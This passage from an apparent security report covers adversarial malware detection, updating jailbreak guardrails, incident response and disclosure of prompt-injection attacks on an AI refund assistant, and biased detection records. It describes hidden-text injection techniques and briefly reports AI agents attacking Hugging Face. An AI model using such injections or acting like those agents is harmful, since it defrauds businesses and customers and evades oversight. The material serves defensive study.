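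The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and disguised malicious apps by adding up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each. In one test, the disguised apps never entered the retraining data, while in another they replaced the originals there, so the detector could learn from them. "Evasion" is the share of otherwise detected malware that the attacker got past the detector, calculated slightly differently in the two tests.

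| Detector | Evasion without learning from attacks | Evasion with learning from attacks | F-measure with no attacker | F-measure with attacks and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 100% | 100% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Random forest | 100% | 80% | 38.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55% | 37.5% | 17.4% |
| DRMD | 100% | 26% | 43.6% | 32.3% |
| DeepSets, fixed list of features | 97% | 20% | 42.9% | 33.7% |
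| DeepSets, any feature | 96% | 24% | 48.1% | 36.7% |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

Learning from the attacks greatly improved the best detectors but didn't help DREBIN. DREBIN adds up feature weights, much like the spam filter described at the start. Retraining changes the weights, but an attacker who can see the new weights can probably still find harmless features that outweigh the malicious ones.

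The researchers also tried an attacker who kept changing each app until the detector was confident enough not to select it for labelling. Against this attacker, the lowest evasion rate among detectors that relied on retraining was 15%. But the F-measure of DeepSets with any feature, the best detector without an attacker, fell further, from 36.7% to 30.3%.

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets so that adding a feature can never lower an app's malware score. In the spam filter described at the start, the spammer could lower a message's score by adding "meeting". Setting that word's weight to zero prevents this, but the filter then also blocks a colleague's message that contains "free", "click" and "meeting", because its score rises from −1.5 to 0.5.

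MalSets has a similar drawback. With no attacker, it scores about ten points lower than DeepSets with any feature. When every malicious app is disguised, it scores 1.7 points higher, or 8.1 points higher against the attacker who also avoids labelling. If DeepSets' score fell in proportion to the share of malware that is disguised, MalSets would be the better choice once that share exceeded about 85%, or 55% against the more careful attacker. The share could rise quickly once malware authors learned that the disguise works.

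The experiment covers one collection of apps and attackers who only add code. An attacker who can remove malicious features without breaking the malware might still evade MalSets. But the comparison shows why a designer should ask what made an attack possible before collecting more examples of it, since DREBIN's designers could have kept labelling disguised apps without fixing the weakness.

### How an update can make a defence worse

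An update overfits to the last attack if it learns details that the next attack won't share. This may have happened in Sangfor's system. After the guardrail's fifth update fell short of the release standard, the system trained the model further on all the accumulated data. According to Ming and colleagues, this raised the scores on all five known threats, but in their results the score on the sixth, which the guardrail had not yet learned, fell from 73.2% to 68.7%. This is a single comparison, so the fall could be due to chance, but tests on the known threats alone would not have revealed it.

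Defenders can check for overfitting as they would in forensic software, by testing the updated system on an attack family left out of its training. A test on variants from the same generator that produced the training data is much easier to pass, and passing may show only that the system has learned patterns specific to that generator.

Updates can also weaken protection against older attacks, because a neural network's performance on earlier tasks can fall sharply after it learns from new data. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) divides the remedies into three groups. Developers can discourage changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, mix old examples into the new training data, or add separate parts to the network for new tasks.

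*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of updating a small guardrail on ten types of jailbreak. One retrained the whole model, and the other trained only a small number of added parameters. After either update, the guardrail blocked nearly all the new attacks, but its F-measure on ordinary safe and unsafe requests was 80% after full retraining and 85% after the lighter update.

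The F-measure of 80% may mean that full retraining on attacks taught the model to block almost every request. Of the 954 ordinary requests in the test, 640 were unsafe. If the F-measure was calculated for unsafe requests, as is usual, a guardrail that blocked everything would have scored 80.3%. The success rate against jailbreaks would not show this problem, because it is measured only on attacks.

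The test also favoured AdaptiveGuard, because the researchers used only attacks that its own detector had recognised as new. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats, the detector missed both kinds of misinformation because they looked like ordinary text, so the guardrail never learned from them.

Ming and colleagues reduced false positives by training the guardrail on legitimate requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. On gambling-related requests, the update raised the share of harmful ones caught from 43% to 99% and cut the false positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. Including easy examples also helped. When the researchers trained only on examples that the old guardrail had misclassified or classified with low confidence, the updated guardrail caught 90% of the harmful requests and had a false positive rate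 of 8.8%.

Sangfor's release rule protects against sudden forgetting but not gradual decline, because it compares each version only with the one before and allows a loss of up to five points on an earlier threat. Four successive losses of four points would all pass but would lower a score from 97% to 81%. No such decline occurred in the six reported rounds. A company could prevent this by comparing each new version's score with the best score of any earlier version.

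### Retiring old defences

Defenders who add a rule after every attack eventually have many rules for attacks that nobody uses any more. If an email provider has 200 rules and each wrongly blocks a different 0.01% of legitimate mail, together they block 2%. Every rule also takes time to run and maintain. Katz and Livshits (2016) observe in *Toward an Evidence-based Design for Reactive Security Policies and Mechanisms* that attackers often abandon old methods, but defenders rarely switch off the corresponding protection because they often can't prove it is no longer useful.

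Katz and Livshits propose switching protections on and off according to evidence of current attacks. They tested this by simulating the use of rules from Snort, a program that detects attacks in network traffic, on records covering about nine years. Disabling rules when there was no sign of the attacks they were meant to stop removed about 9.2 million false positives, or about 20%. The system missed a moderate number of attacks as a result, but they found that it could respond in time to prevent mass exploitation when an attack reappeared.

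Attackers may have given up because a rule works, so a lack of attacks doesn't prove that the rule is useless. The provider can test this by letting the rule record matches without blocking them. If the old spam returns, the provider can switch blocking back on, though some unwanted messages will have got through. It should also keep examples of the old attack to test whether later versions of the filter still stop it. A hospital can't experiment as freely with a rule that protects patient records.

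## How should an organisation respond to an attack, and who should see the record of it?

After an attack, an organisation has to limit the harm, find out what happened and decide whom to tell, as well as update its filters. These tasks can conflict. An organisation that blocks an attacker early learns less about the attacker, and a detailed record that helps one defender make a repair can give someone else a working attack.

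### One incident from alarm to closure

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, a widely used incident response guide from the US standards institute NIST. It explains why the 2012 version had become outdated. Incidents were relatively rare then, and most organisations recovered within a day or two, so they could review each incident afterwards and prepare for the next. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new guide recommends sharing many lessons as soon as somebody identifies them. For a defender with an attacker model, this means correcting the model during the incident.

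Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails and approve refunds of up to $50. In the shop's attacker model, attackers want customers' data and write their instructions in visible text. On Monday morning, an alarm shows that the assistant has approved 20 refunds in an hour, all to the same three bank accounts.

Triage means checking that an incident is real and deciding how urgent it is. The shop's staff open the emails and find a message to the assistant, written in white on a white background, that the goods have already come back. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on data, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. The shop is losing $1,000 an hour, so this incident comes before a staff laptop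 with unwanted advertising software.

Containment stops an incident from spreading. The shop suspends automatic refunds, so a person has to approve each one. The NIST guide recommends that a written policy state who may disconnect or shut down systems, and notes that senior leaders may keep the most disruptive decisions for themselves. The shop should let junior staff suspend automatic refunds, because they can reverse that decision in a minute. If they had to wait eight hours for a manager, the delay would cost $8,000.

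Before changing anything else, the shop saves the emails, the assistant's instructions and version number, and a log of the assistant's actions as evidence. Investigators also record their own actions and protect both sets of records from alteration. A formal chain of custody documents everyone who has handled a piece of evidence. Nelson and colleagues don't expect one in every incident, since most malware cases never reach a court. But the shop should decide early whether it may want to prosecute, because it can't reconstruct a missing chain of custody later.

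Evidence from AI systems can disappear quickly. In a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. If the shop's supplier replaces the language model the day after an attack, investigators may be unable to reproduce the attack.

Next, investigators work out how far the attack has spread. They should check other possible targets, because a superficial search can leave the attacker active elsewhere. In the example, they find the same hidden text in emails to a second assistant that handles exchanges. The shop then removes the malicious emails, closes the fraudster's accounts and fixes the weakness. The NIST guide suggests considering how long each measure should last. The shop might strip invisible text from emails as a temporary fix, and later send all refunds to the card that paid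 for the goods, which removes this way of stealing money.

During recovery, the shop tests the repair, turns automatic refunds back on and watches them closely. It closes the incident when the recovery meets criteria set in advance, and writes a report on what happened, how staff responded and what they learned.

Each of these steps can reveal a mistake in the attacker model. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving everyone with a role in the response the authority they need, but they don't say who should be in charge of an attacker model. The table shows one way the shop could divide authority.

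| Step | What the shop finds | Change to the attacker model | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | The attacker is taking refunds | Add money to the possible goals | Incident lead, provisionally |
| Containment | He moves the instruction to an attached PDF within 20 minutes | Treat him as adaptive | Incident lead, provisionally |
| Evidence | He spent six weeks sending test messages from an ordinary account | Assume that attackers can study the assistant's replies | Head of security |
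| Repair | Testers get past the first fix by using tiny text | Extend the threat set to all text that is hard for people to see | Owner of the assistant |
| Recovery | No new attempts arrive for a month | None, because he may have moved to another shop | Nobody |
| Review | The bank links the accounts to a large fraud group | Assume a larger budget and more skill | Senior leaders |

The incident lead can make temporary changes within minutes. The assistant's owner approves the larger threat set because a filter built to withstand it may block more honest customers. Senior leaders approve the final change because defending against a well-funded group costs more.

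The shop should treat its early view of the attacker's goal as a hypothesis. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test's scoring worked. People had first presumed that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers.

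### Guidance for incidents that involve AI

NIST was still planning its guidance on AI incidents in May 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, presented at a workshop that month, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident. One covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, poisoning and model theft. The other covers harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI, such as when a criminal gets a model's help with a weapon or a system fails in critical infrastructure. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover the attacks and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

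The category affects who has the evidence. The hidden text in the shop's emails is an attack on its AI system, and the shop has the logs. If a fraudster instead used a public chatbot to write convincing refund requests to human staff, the chatbot's developer would have most of the evidence. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asks what advice would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. He also asks which real incidents justify new guidance at all, so NIST had not yet decided how much of the existing process needs to change.

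Other documents partly fill the gap. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a preliminary draft on managing the security risks of AI systems. CoSAI, an industry coalition, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) to help security teams prepare for AI incidents. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, presented a guidebook with a checklist for such incidents. The checklist includes who makes decisions, how to preserve evidence and whether to keep watching an attacker or intervene.

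### Blocking an attacker or watching for longer

An attacker who doesn't know the defender has noticed him may reveal more of his methods. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to balance the value of observing him against the need to recover quickly. They warn that delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems.

A rough calculation shows what the shop would need to believe to justify waiting. Let h be the harm per hour and t the number of hours it keeps watching. Let p be the probability that it learns something it would otherwise have missed, and V the harm it could then prevent. Let q be the probability that the attack gets much worse in the meantime, and E the extra harm if it does. Watching is worthwhile if:

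`p × V > h × t + q × E`

The shop is losing $1,000 an hour, so watching the attacker for six hours costs $6,000. Suppose there is a 30% chance of discovering a second weakness that would otherwise cost $30,000. The expected benefit is $9,000, so watching seems worthwhile. But if there is also a 1% chance that he reaches the customer database and does $1 million of harm, the expected cost rises to $16,000 and the shop should block him.

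These probabilities are guesses, and q is especially hard to estimate because the shop doesn't yet know what the attacker can do. The calculation is still useful because it shows that a small chance of a disaster can outweigh a good chance of learning something. The shop should repeat the calculation as the incident develops. If the attacker has sent the same message for three hours, the shop will probably learn little from a fourth, which will cost another $1,000.

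The shop may be able to keep watching the attacker while preventing most of the harm. The assistant could tell him that his refund is approved while the shop withholds the payment, much as Facebook let suspected phishers see messages that it hid from everyone else. He might not notice until he checks his bank account. The shop could also redirect his emails to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the assistant with no access to real customers' records. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting lawyers before using a sandbox. Withholding payments would also delay refunds to honest customers mistaken for attackers.

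The calculation also leaves out who suffers the harm. If the shop loses its own money while it watches, it accepts that loss in exchange for the information, but if the attacker is copying customers' addresses, the customers bear a risk they haven't agreed to while the shop gets most of the benefit. An organisation has a weaker case for watching when other people would be harmed, and almost none when the harm is irreversible. For example, if a developer spends a week studying a user who is collecting instructions for a weapon, the developer can't take those instructions back afterwards.

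The shop can keep learning about the attacker after it blocks him. It still has its saved emails, and his next attempt shows how he responds to the block. In the example, the shop learned more about his ability to adapt from his switch to a PDF within 20 minutes than it would have from another hour of identical emails.

### What people do with attacks they receive

The owner of an attacked account needs some information to repair it. But an attack on a language model is often just text, so anyone who can read it can copy it. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this problem using 563,349 attack records from the online game Tensor Trust, dating from June 2023 to February 2024.

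Each player in the game has a virtual bank account, guarded by a language model that follows instructions the player writes. The model should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the right code. Other players submit text to trick the model. An attack succeeds if the model's whole reply is "access granted", and the attacker then takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Players can read the full text of every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the result.

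The researchers compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. Comparing players who received an attack with players who didn't would be misleading, because active players both receive and make more attacks. For each attack that a player received for the first time, the researchers chose up to five others that had circulated during the previous 24 hours. Other players had sent these to accounts with the same language model and a similar balance, but this player didn't receive them in the next two weeks. The table shows how often players used each kind of text against somebody else within a week.

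| Text | Share that the player reused |
|---|---|
| Received, and the attack succeeded | 10.0% |
| Received, and the model revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and the model's reply only began with "access granted" | 1.0% |
| Received, and the attack failed in other ways | 0.72% |
| Circulated, but the player never received it | 0.03% |

After adjusting for each text's popularity and for differences between texts, the researchers still found a gap of 8.8 to 10.0 percentage points between successful attacks and texts that players never received.

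The third row suggests that players copied attacks that had worked, rather than ones that only appeared to. In these near-misses, the model added words after "access granted", so the attacker got nothing. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that 98% of a sample of such replies granted access fully or partly. Yet players reused near-misses about as rarely as other failures, once the researchers had accounted for differences between the attacks.

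Players might have learned the attacks from friends or a shared chat group instead of from their records. If so, they should also have used the same attacker's other texts, but the researchers found that they used those no more often than the comparison texts. A general link between the two players is therefore an unlikely explanation, though an attacker could still have shared one particular text outside the game.

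The records mostly helped people who were already attacking. The reuse rate was 17.4 points higher for successful attacks than for failed ones among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, but only 0.4 points higher among those who had made none. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received. Texts that attackers had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks the researchers traced, but 23.2% of the successes. Some of those attackers might have found an equally good text without the record.

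### Did players repair their defences?

After 27% of successful attacks, owners returned to the game within a week. In 78% of those cases they put a changed defence in place, in 45% they used the attack or a variant of it against someone else, and in many they did both.

To measure whether the changes helped, the researchers looked at later attacks from the same family. In the 218 cases where the target faced such attacks both before and after the change, the success rate fell 30 points, from 54% to 24%. But attacks can also become less effective for other reasons, such as many players learning to resist them. Against other defenders, the success rate of the same families fell 2 points over the same periods, from 30% to 28%. Subtracting this leaves a drop of 28 points.

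The main estimate uses the 203 cases that also had attacks on other defenders in both periods, and gives more weight to the more precise comparisons. The estimated fall was 24.5 points larger for the target than for other defenders (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 36.2). The fall was 47.4 points when the researchers counted only exact copies of the original attack, and 16.5 points when they used a looser definition of a family. Like the retrained guards discussed earlier, the players' repairs seem to have worked better against the attack they had seen than against related attacks.

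The 203 cases are less than 2% of the successful attacks in this part of the study, and they involve unusually common attack families. Players also chose whether to change their defences, and attackers chose whether to come back. A player who made a careful repair may have differed from one who did nothing in ways the records don't show.

A more basic limit is that everyone in the game could read the full text. Because no group of players received only a description, the study can't show how much of the improvement depended on seeing the exact words. It also shows only that an attack reached a player's account, not whether the player opened the record.

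Tensor Trust also differs from most workplaces. Its players chose a game that rewarded them for attacking each other, they risked only virtual money, and the language models date from 2023. A hospital that receives a report of an attack will not normally use it against another hospital, so the 10.0% reuse rate is weak evidence about sharing between hospitals. The rate is more relevant to a service with many anonymous users, some of whom may be attackers.

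### A description instead of the full text

Chen and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a service could describe the technique and the instruction it defeated without showing the full attack. In the shop's case, the service might report that an email contained invisible text claiming that the customer had returned the goods. That may be enough for the owner of a similar assistant to look for invisible text, without revealing the exact wording that worked.

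A description may still teach an attacker the technique. After near-misses, players rarely reused the exact text, but they used variants of it nearly as often as after successful attacks. This suggests that people can learn an approach without copying the words. A vague description could also slow the repair. If the owner took two days longer to fix the assistant while the attacker was stealing $1,000 an hour, the delay would cost $48,000.

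The researchers also suggest that a service could release the full text only after the owner has changed the defence. It could also let the owner run the attack against the new defence without exporting the text. Players often ran such tests themselves, so the tool would support something defenders already want to do. Of the reuse of successful attacks over two weeks, 81% happened within a day. Withholding the text for a day might therefore prevent much of this reuse, or players might just reuse the attack a day later. An experiment could measure the effects on repair and reuse by giving some owners the full text, some a description and some delayed access.

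### Sharing with other organisations

A defender who keeps an attack secret leaves others exposed to it. Nelson and colleagues point out that the same attacks often affect several organisations at once, and that sharing ways to detect them lowers attackers' return on investment. The fraudster in the example spent six weeks developing his attack. If he can use it on ten shops, that is less than a week of work per shop. But if the first shop warns the other nine in time, he has to recover all six weeks of work from that shop alone.

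Many industries have information-sharing centres for such warnings. A company that supplies the same assistant to many shops could also notice an attack on one and protect the rest. But it would have access to sensitive data from all of them, so each shop's contract should state what the company may share and what it may do without asking, such as switching off a service.

This kind of sharing differs from reporting an incident to the authorities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. The shop may be free to choose what it tells other shops, but it has to tell a regulator whatever the law requires.

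NIST's general guide recommends that only authorised people see the full record, because it can contain details of weaknesses and of staff who may have done something wrong. The shop could divide its information as follows.

| Recipient | What they need | What the shop can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident responders | The full record | Nothing that bears on their work |
| Other shops | Signs of the attack and ways to stop it | Customers' data, and the full text unless they need it for testing |
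| Police and regulators | Evidence and whatever the law requires | Unrelated customers' data |
| Affected customers | What happened to their data or money, and what to do next | The attack text |
| The public | What happened and what the shop has changed | Anything that works as a ready-made attack |

Other shops may need the full text if a description isn't enough to build a reliable filter. The first shop can then share it under an agreement that limits who may read it. This would not stop a dishonest employee from copying the text, but it would expose it to far fewer people than a public report would.

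### What outsiders can learn from developers' reports

Language model developers also publish threat reports on people who misuse their products. These reports typically describe what the users were trying to do, how they used the model and how the company responded, often by closing their accounts. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state-backed group that uses several accounts with one AI provider to run hacking operations. The provider can connect those accounts and read the conversations, while each victim sees only the attack on its own systems. A developer's report can therefore give other defenders evidence about attackers' goals and methods that they couldn't collect themselves.

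That evidence is much better for showing that a kind of misuse has happened than for measuring how common it is, because the company chooses which cases to publish and can include only those it has detected. If it reports closing 50 accounts for fraud, readers can't tell whether it examined a thousand accounts or a million. They usually can't check who was behind the accounts or whether the same people returned under other names. The company has legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as protecting users' privacy and not teaching attackers how it found them, but it also has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

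The same difficulty arises when a developer reports on its own systems. OpenAI published its findings about the Hugging Face attack alongside reports from two independent organisations, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived people. METR also wants them to trace the causes, including any training that reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower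 one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

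## What can be learned about attacks that were not observed?

A record of attacks contains only the attacks that somebody detected. Defenders search some places harder than others, so they may detect a larger share of the attacks there, and the record can then show the wrong proportions. They also often use the record to decide where to search.

Suppose poachers set 50 snares (wire traps) in the north of a wildlife park and 50 in the south. Rangers spend 80% of their time in the north and find 80% of the snares there, but only 20% of those in the south. They therefore record 40 snares in the north and 10 in the south. A manager who allocates patrols according to this record will keep the 80/20 split. If the poachers don't change their behaviour, next year's record will look the same and seem to confirm the decision.

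### Correcting for missed attacks

Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the true numbers, 40/0.8 = 50 and 10/0.2 = 50. But the record doesn't contain the detection rates, and a wrong rate gives a wrong estimate. If the manager believes rangers find 40% of the snares in the south, the estimate there falls from 50 to 25.

Low detection rates also make the estimate unreliable. If rangers have an independent 20% chance of finding each snare in the south, the estimate there will typically be off by about 14 snares, compared with three or four in the north. At a detection rate of 2%, rangers would find nothing in more than a third of years, and in those years the manager would estimate that there were no snares. If rangers never visit the south, they will find no snares there, however many there are.

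The manager can measure the detection rate by hiding 100 dummy snares and counting how many the rangers find. Alternatively, two teams can search the same area separately, with the first team disarming the snares it finds but leaving them in place. Suppose the first team finds 20 snares and the second finds 15, including six of the first team's 20. The second team's detection rate is about 6/20, or 30%, which implies a total of 15/0.3 = 50 snares. This estimate will be too low if some snares are so well hidden that both teams tend to miss them. Using dummy snares will also give too low a total if they are hidden less carefully than poachers' snares.

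### Runaway feedback loops

In the park example, the error stays the same from year to year. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows that such an error can also grow. Predictive policing software uses crime records to direct officers, who then add the crimes they discover to the records.

The researchers represent the records as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Every day, the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour.

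If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits is random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start, so the officer's later discoveries don't correct the original bias. With 40 red and 10 black balls, the red area gets 80% of visits on average, and the result typically differs from this by about six percentage points.

If the areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the visits. This proof covers only the final outcome, which can take a very long time to arrive. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each area, it would typically have to grow more than a billionfold before the second area got even 90% of visits. Visits shift much faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the software gradually discards old records.

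Ensign and colleagues simulated a faster case with data from Oakland, California. They used estimated drug use as the true crime rate and compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). The first should have received 56.7% of the visits, but its share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents helped, because in the simulation these reports didn't depend on where officers went. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 60% of the visits.

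Their correction discards discoveries more often in areas that officers visit more often. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in one area and 100 in another, and discovers a crime on 10% of days in each. The officer would record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The software keeps 10% of the discoveries from the first area and 90% of those from the second, which leaves nine from each. Keeping all 100 and weighting each in inverse proportion to how often officers visit its area would waste less data.

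In the simulations, the corrected model settled at about the right split. The correction assumes that a day's patrol reveals crime at its true rate in both areas. If officers notice half as much of the crime in one area, the model will still estimate that area's crime rate at half what it should be. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rates.

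### Field tests of poaching predictions

Some anti-poaching models allow for missed detections. A snare proves that poaching took place, but a patrol that finds nothing may have missed it. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) trained several classifiers on patrol records from one-kilometre squares. Every classifier learned from all the finds but ignored patrols that found nothing and covered less than a minimum distance. This minimum differed between classifiers, so short patrols without finds counted for less overall. The combined model still predicts where rangers will find poaching, rather than where poaching happens.

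The researchers tested these predictions for five months at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and four months at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled and didn't tell the rangers which ones the model rated as risky. The table shows the number of squares where rangers found signs of poaching.

| Trial | Share of high-risk squares | Share of low-risk squares | High-risk squares per 100 km patrolled | Low-risk squares per 100 km patrolled |
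|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 33% | 20% | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 47% | 8% | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 33% | 0% | 13.5 | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 32% | 0% | 9.8 | 0 |

The Srepok results are more convincing because rangers made a similar effort in high-risk and low-risk areas. At Murchison Falls, they patrolled the high-risk squares more thoroughly, which would produce more finds there even if the model were useless. In the first trial, rangers found more poaching per kilometre in low-risk areas, although they made only two finds there. Over both trials, they found poaching in 43% of high-risk squares and 13% of low-risk ones, a ratio of more than three to one, but the ratio per kilometre is only about 1.6. Dividing by distance may overcorrect, because a second snare in the same square doesn't add to the count.

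During the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. This suggests the predictions were useful, but there was no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed. The tests also don't show whether patrols deter poachers. That would require comparing later poaching in places that received extra patrols with poaching in similar places that didn't.

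### Paying for information

Random inspection gives every place a known chance of a visit, so its results can be used to estimate how widespread attacks are, which patrols of known hotspots alone can't do. Suppose rangers visit 100 squares a month and find poaching in 40% of known hotspots but only 5% of randomly chosen squares. If they move ten visits a month from hotspots to random squares, they make 3.5 fewer finds a month, but over a year they make 120 random visits and find poaching on about six. If they notice poaching in half of the squares where it occurs, about 10% of the park's squares are affected, though with only six finds the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

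Similarly, a bank often can't tell whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. It could let a random 1% of these payments through. Suppose it blocks 10,000 payments a month, of which 60% are fraudulent, with an average loss of $80. Releasing 100 of them would cost about $4,800, and the bank could then estimate the share of blocked payments that were legitimate to within about ten percentage points. A language model's developer shouldn't release dangerous instructions this way, but it could have people review a random sample of refused requests. The reviewers may not be able to tell what the user intended.

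Bandit methods choose inspections by weighing likely finds against what the defender still doesn't know. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays. One common method gives each area a score and visits the area with the highest:

`score = average finds per visit + √(3 ln t / 2n)`

Here t is the number of days so far and n is the number of visits to the area. After 100 days, an area visited 50 times, with finds on 60% of visits, scores 0.60 + 0.37 = 0.97. An area visited five times, with one find, scores 0.20 + 1.18 = 1.38, so the rangers go there next. After five more visits without a find, its score drops below that of the first area.

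Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, adapted this method to patrol planning. Their algorithm, LIZARD, assumes that squares with similar terrain and wildlife have similar find rates, so a visit to one also gives information about the others. They tested it in simulations built from Srepok's patrol data, on a scale where 0 means following the initial records and 100 means the best possible plan. LIZARD scored between 57 and 80 after 200 simulated days, and between 71 and 93 after 500. An earlier method, MINION, scored below zero in all the Srepok tests at both points, so for well over a year exploration can do worse than following the initial records.

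The simulated poachers didn't respond to patrols, and the simulation's ground truth came from ranger records, which are themselves biased. LIZARD also counts only the attacks that rangers find, so it could favour open grassland, where snares are easy to spot, over a forest that contains more of them.

Xu and colleagues originally planned patrols whose only purpose was to collect data where the predictions were least certain. Conservation experts told them that rangers couldn't run such patrols, because they had to prevent poaching in the meantime.

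### When the number of attacks changes

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender facing attackers whose number, types and attack intensity (how many targets each one attacks) can change in each round. Each attacker sees how the defender has divided protection and picks the best targets, without the mistakes that quantal response allows.

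The researchers consider two kinds of feedback. With full information, the defender learns each attacker's type and intensity after every round. With partial information, the defender learns only the total number of attacks on each target. They prove that regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T in both cases, and that no method can guarantee slower growth in general. Halving the average regret per round therefore takes about four times as many rounds.

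The guarantee can take a long time to become useful. One simulated game has two targets, two types of attacker, and at most two attackers per round, each of whom can attack up to two targets. With partial information, the tighter of the two limits on average regret takes about 9,000 rounds to fall to 5% of the range of possible payoffs, though the algorithm may do better in practice.

Even with partial information, the defender in this model counts every attack on every target. This might be realistic for a bank that eventually hears about nearly all thefts from its accounts, but not for a park where most snares go unnoticed. The defender also knows what each target is worth to every type of attacker. With partial information, the sequence of attackers is fixed before the first round, so the theorem doesn't cover a gang that sends more people because its earlier attacks succeeded.

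### Late and scarce labels

Some attacks are recorded only after a delay. Suppose a bank usually receives 30% of a month's fraud disputes by the end of that month and the rest over the next two months. At the end of June, it has 60 disputes for June and 190 for March, which is complete. Dividing 60 by 0.3 gives an estimate of 200 for June, close to March's total, although the raw count is about two thirds lower. But if criminals have switched to small charges that customers take longer to notice, only 15% of June's disputes may have arrived, and the true number would be 400.

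Delays can also corrupt retraining. If the bank treats every undisputed payment as legitimate, most of June's fraud will be labelled legitimate in its newest training data, and the filter may learn to accept it. Waiting three months gives better labels, but the filter is then trained on data that is three months old. As a compromise, the bank could have staff investigate a random sample of recent payments and leave the other undisputed ones out of the training data until their labels are reliable.

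Scarce examples are a problem even when labels arrive immediately. De Nittis and Trovò note that defenders have more data on poaching than on attacks against infrastructure. Yet in a simulation that Xu and colleagues built from poaching data, a defender who relied only on past finds needed six years of records to identify the ten most important of 100 squares. Combining data from similar places can shorten this, if the places are alike in the ways that matter to attackers. Two squares with the same forest and number of deer may differ greatly to poachers if only one is near a road missing from the map.

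### Do patrols deter poachers or move them?

Rangers rarely catch poachers and remove only about 10% of snares, according to an estimate cited by Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020) in *Game Theory on the Ground*. To justify their cost, patrols should therefore also deter poaching. Earlier researchers had found little clear evidence that they do, partly because the effect of past patrols is hard to separate from that of current ones. If rangers patrol an area heavily in May and lightly in June, they will probably find fewer snares in June whether or not the poachers have left.

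Xu and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting a model to patrol records from 2010 to 2016:

`log-odds of a find = a + β × current effort + γ × past effort`

Here the parameter a measures how attractive a square is to poachers, β how much current patrols help rangers find poaching, and γ how much past patrols deter it. Patrol effort is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much effort typically varies. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, one extra standard deviation of effort in a month nearly tripled the odds of finding poaching that month, but lowered the odds the next month by about 15%. One extra standard deviation over a whole year lowered the odds the following year by about 26%.

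The researchers also report deterrence at Murchison Falls, but their yearly estimates of β and γ there match those for Queen Elizabeth to three decimal places. Two separate parks would be very unlikely to produce identical figures, so the Murchison Falls estimates add little independent support for deterrence.

Some poachers seem to have moved rather than stopped. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up using the Queen Elizabeth data, found that more patrols in neighbouring squares were followed by a higher chance of finding poaching in the square between them. The estimated effect was positive for all three neighbourhood sizes tested.

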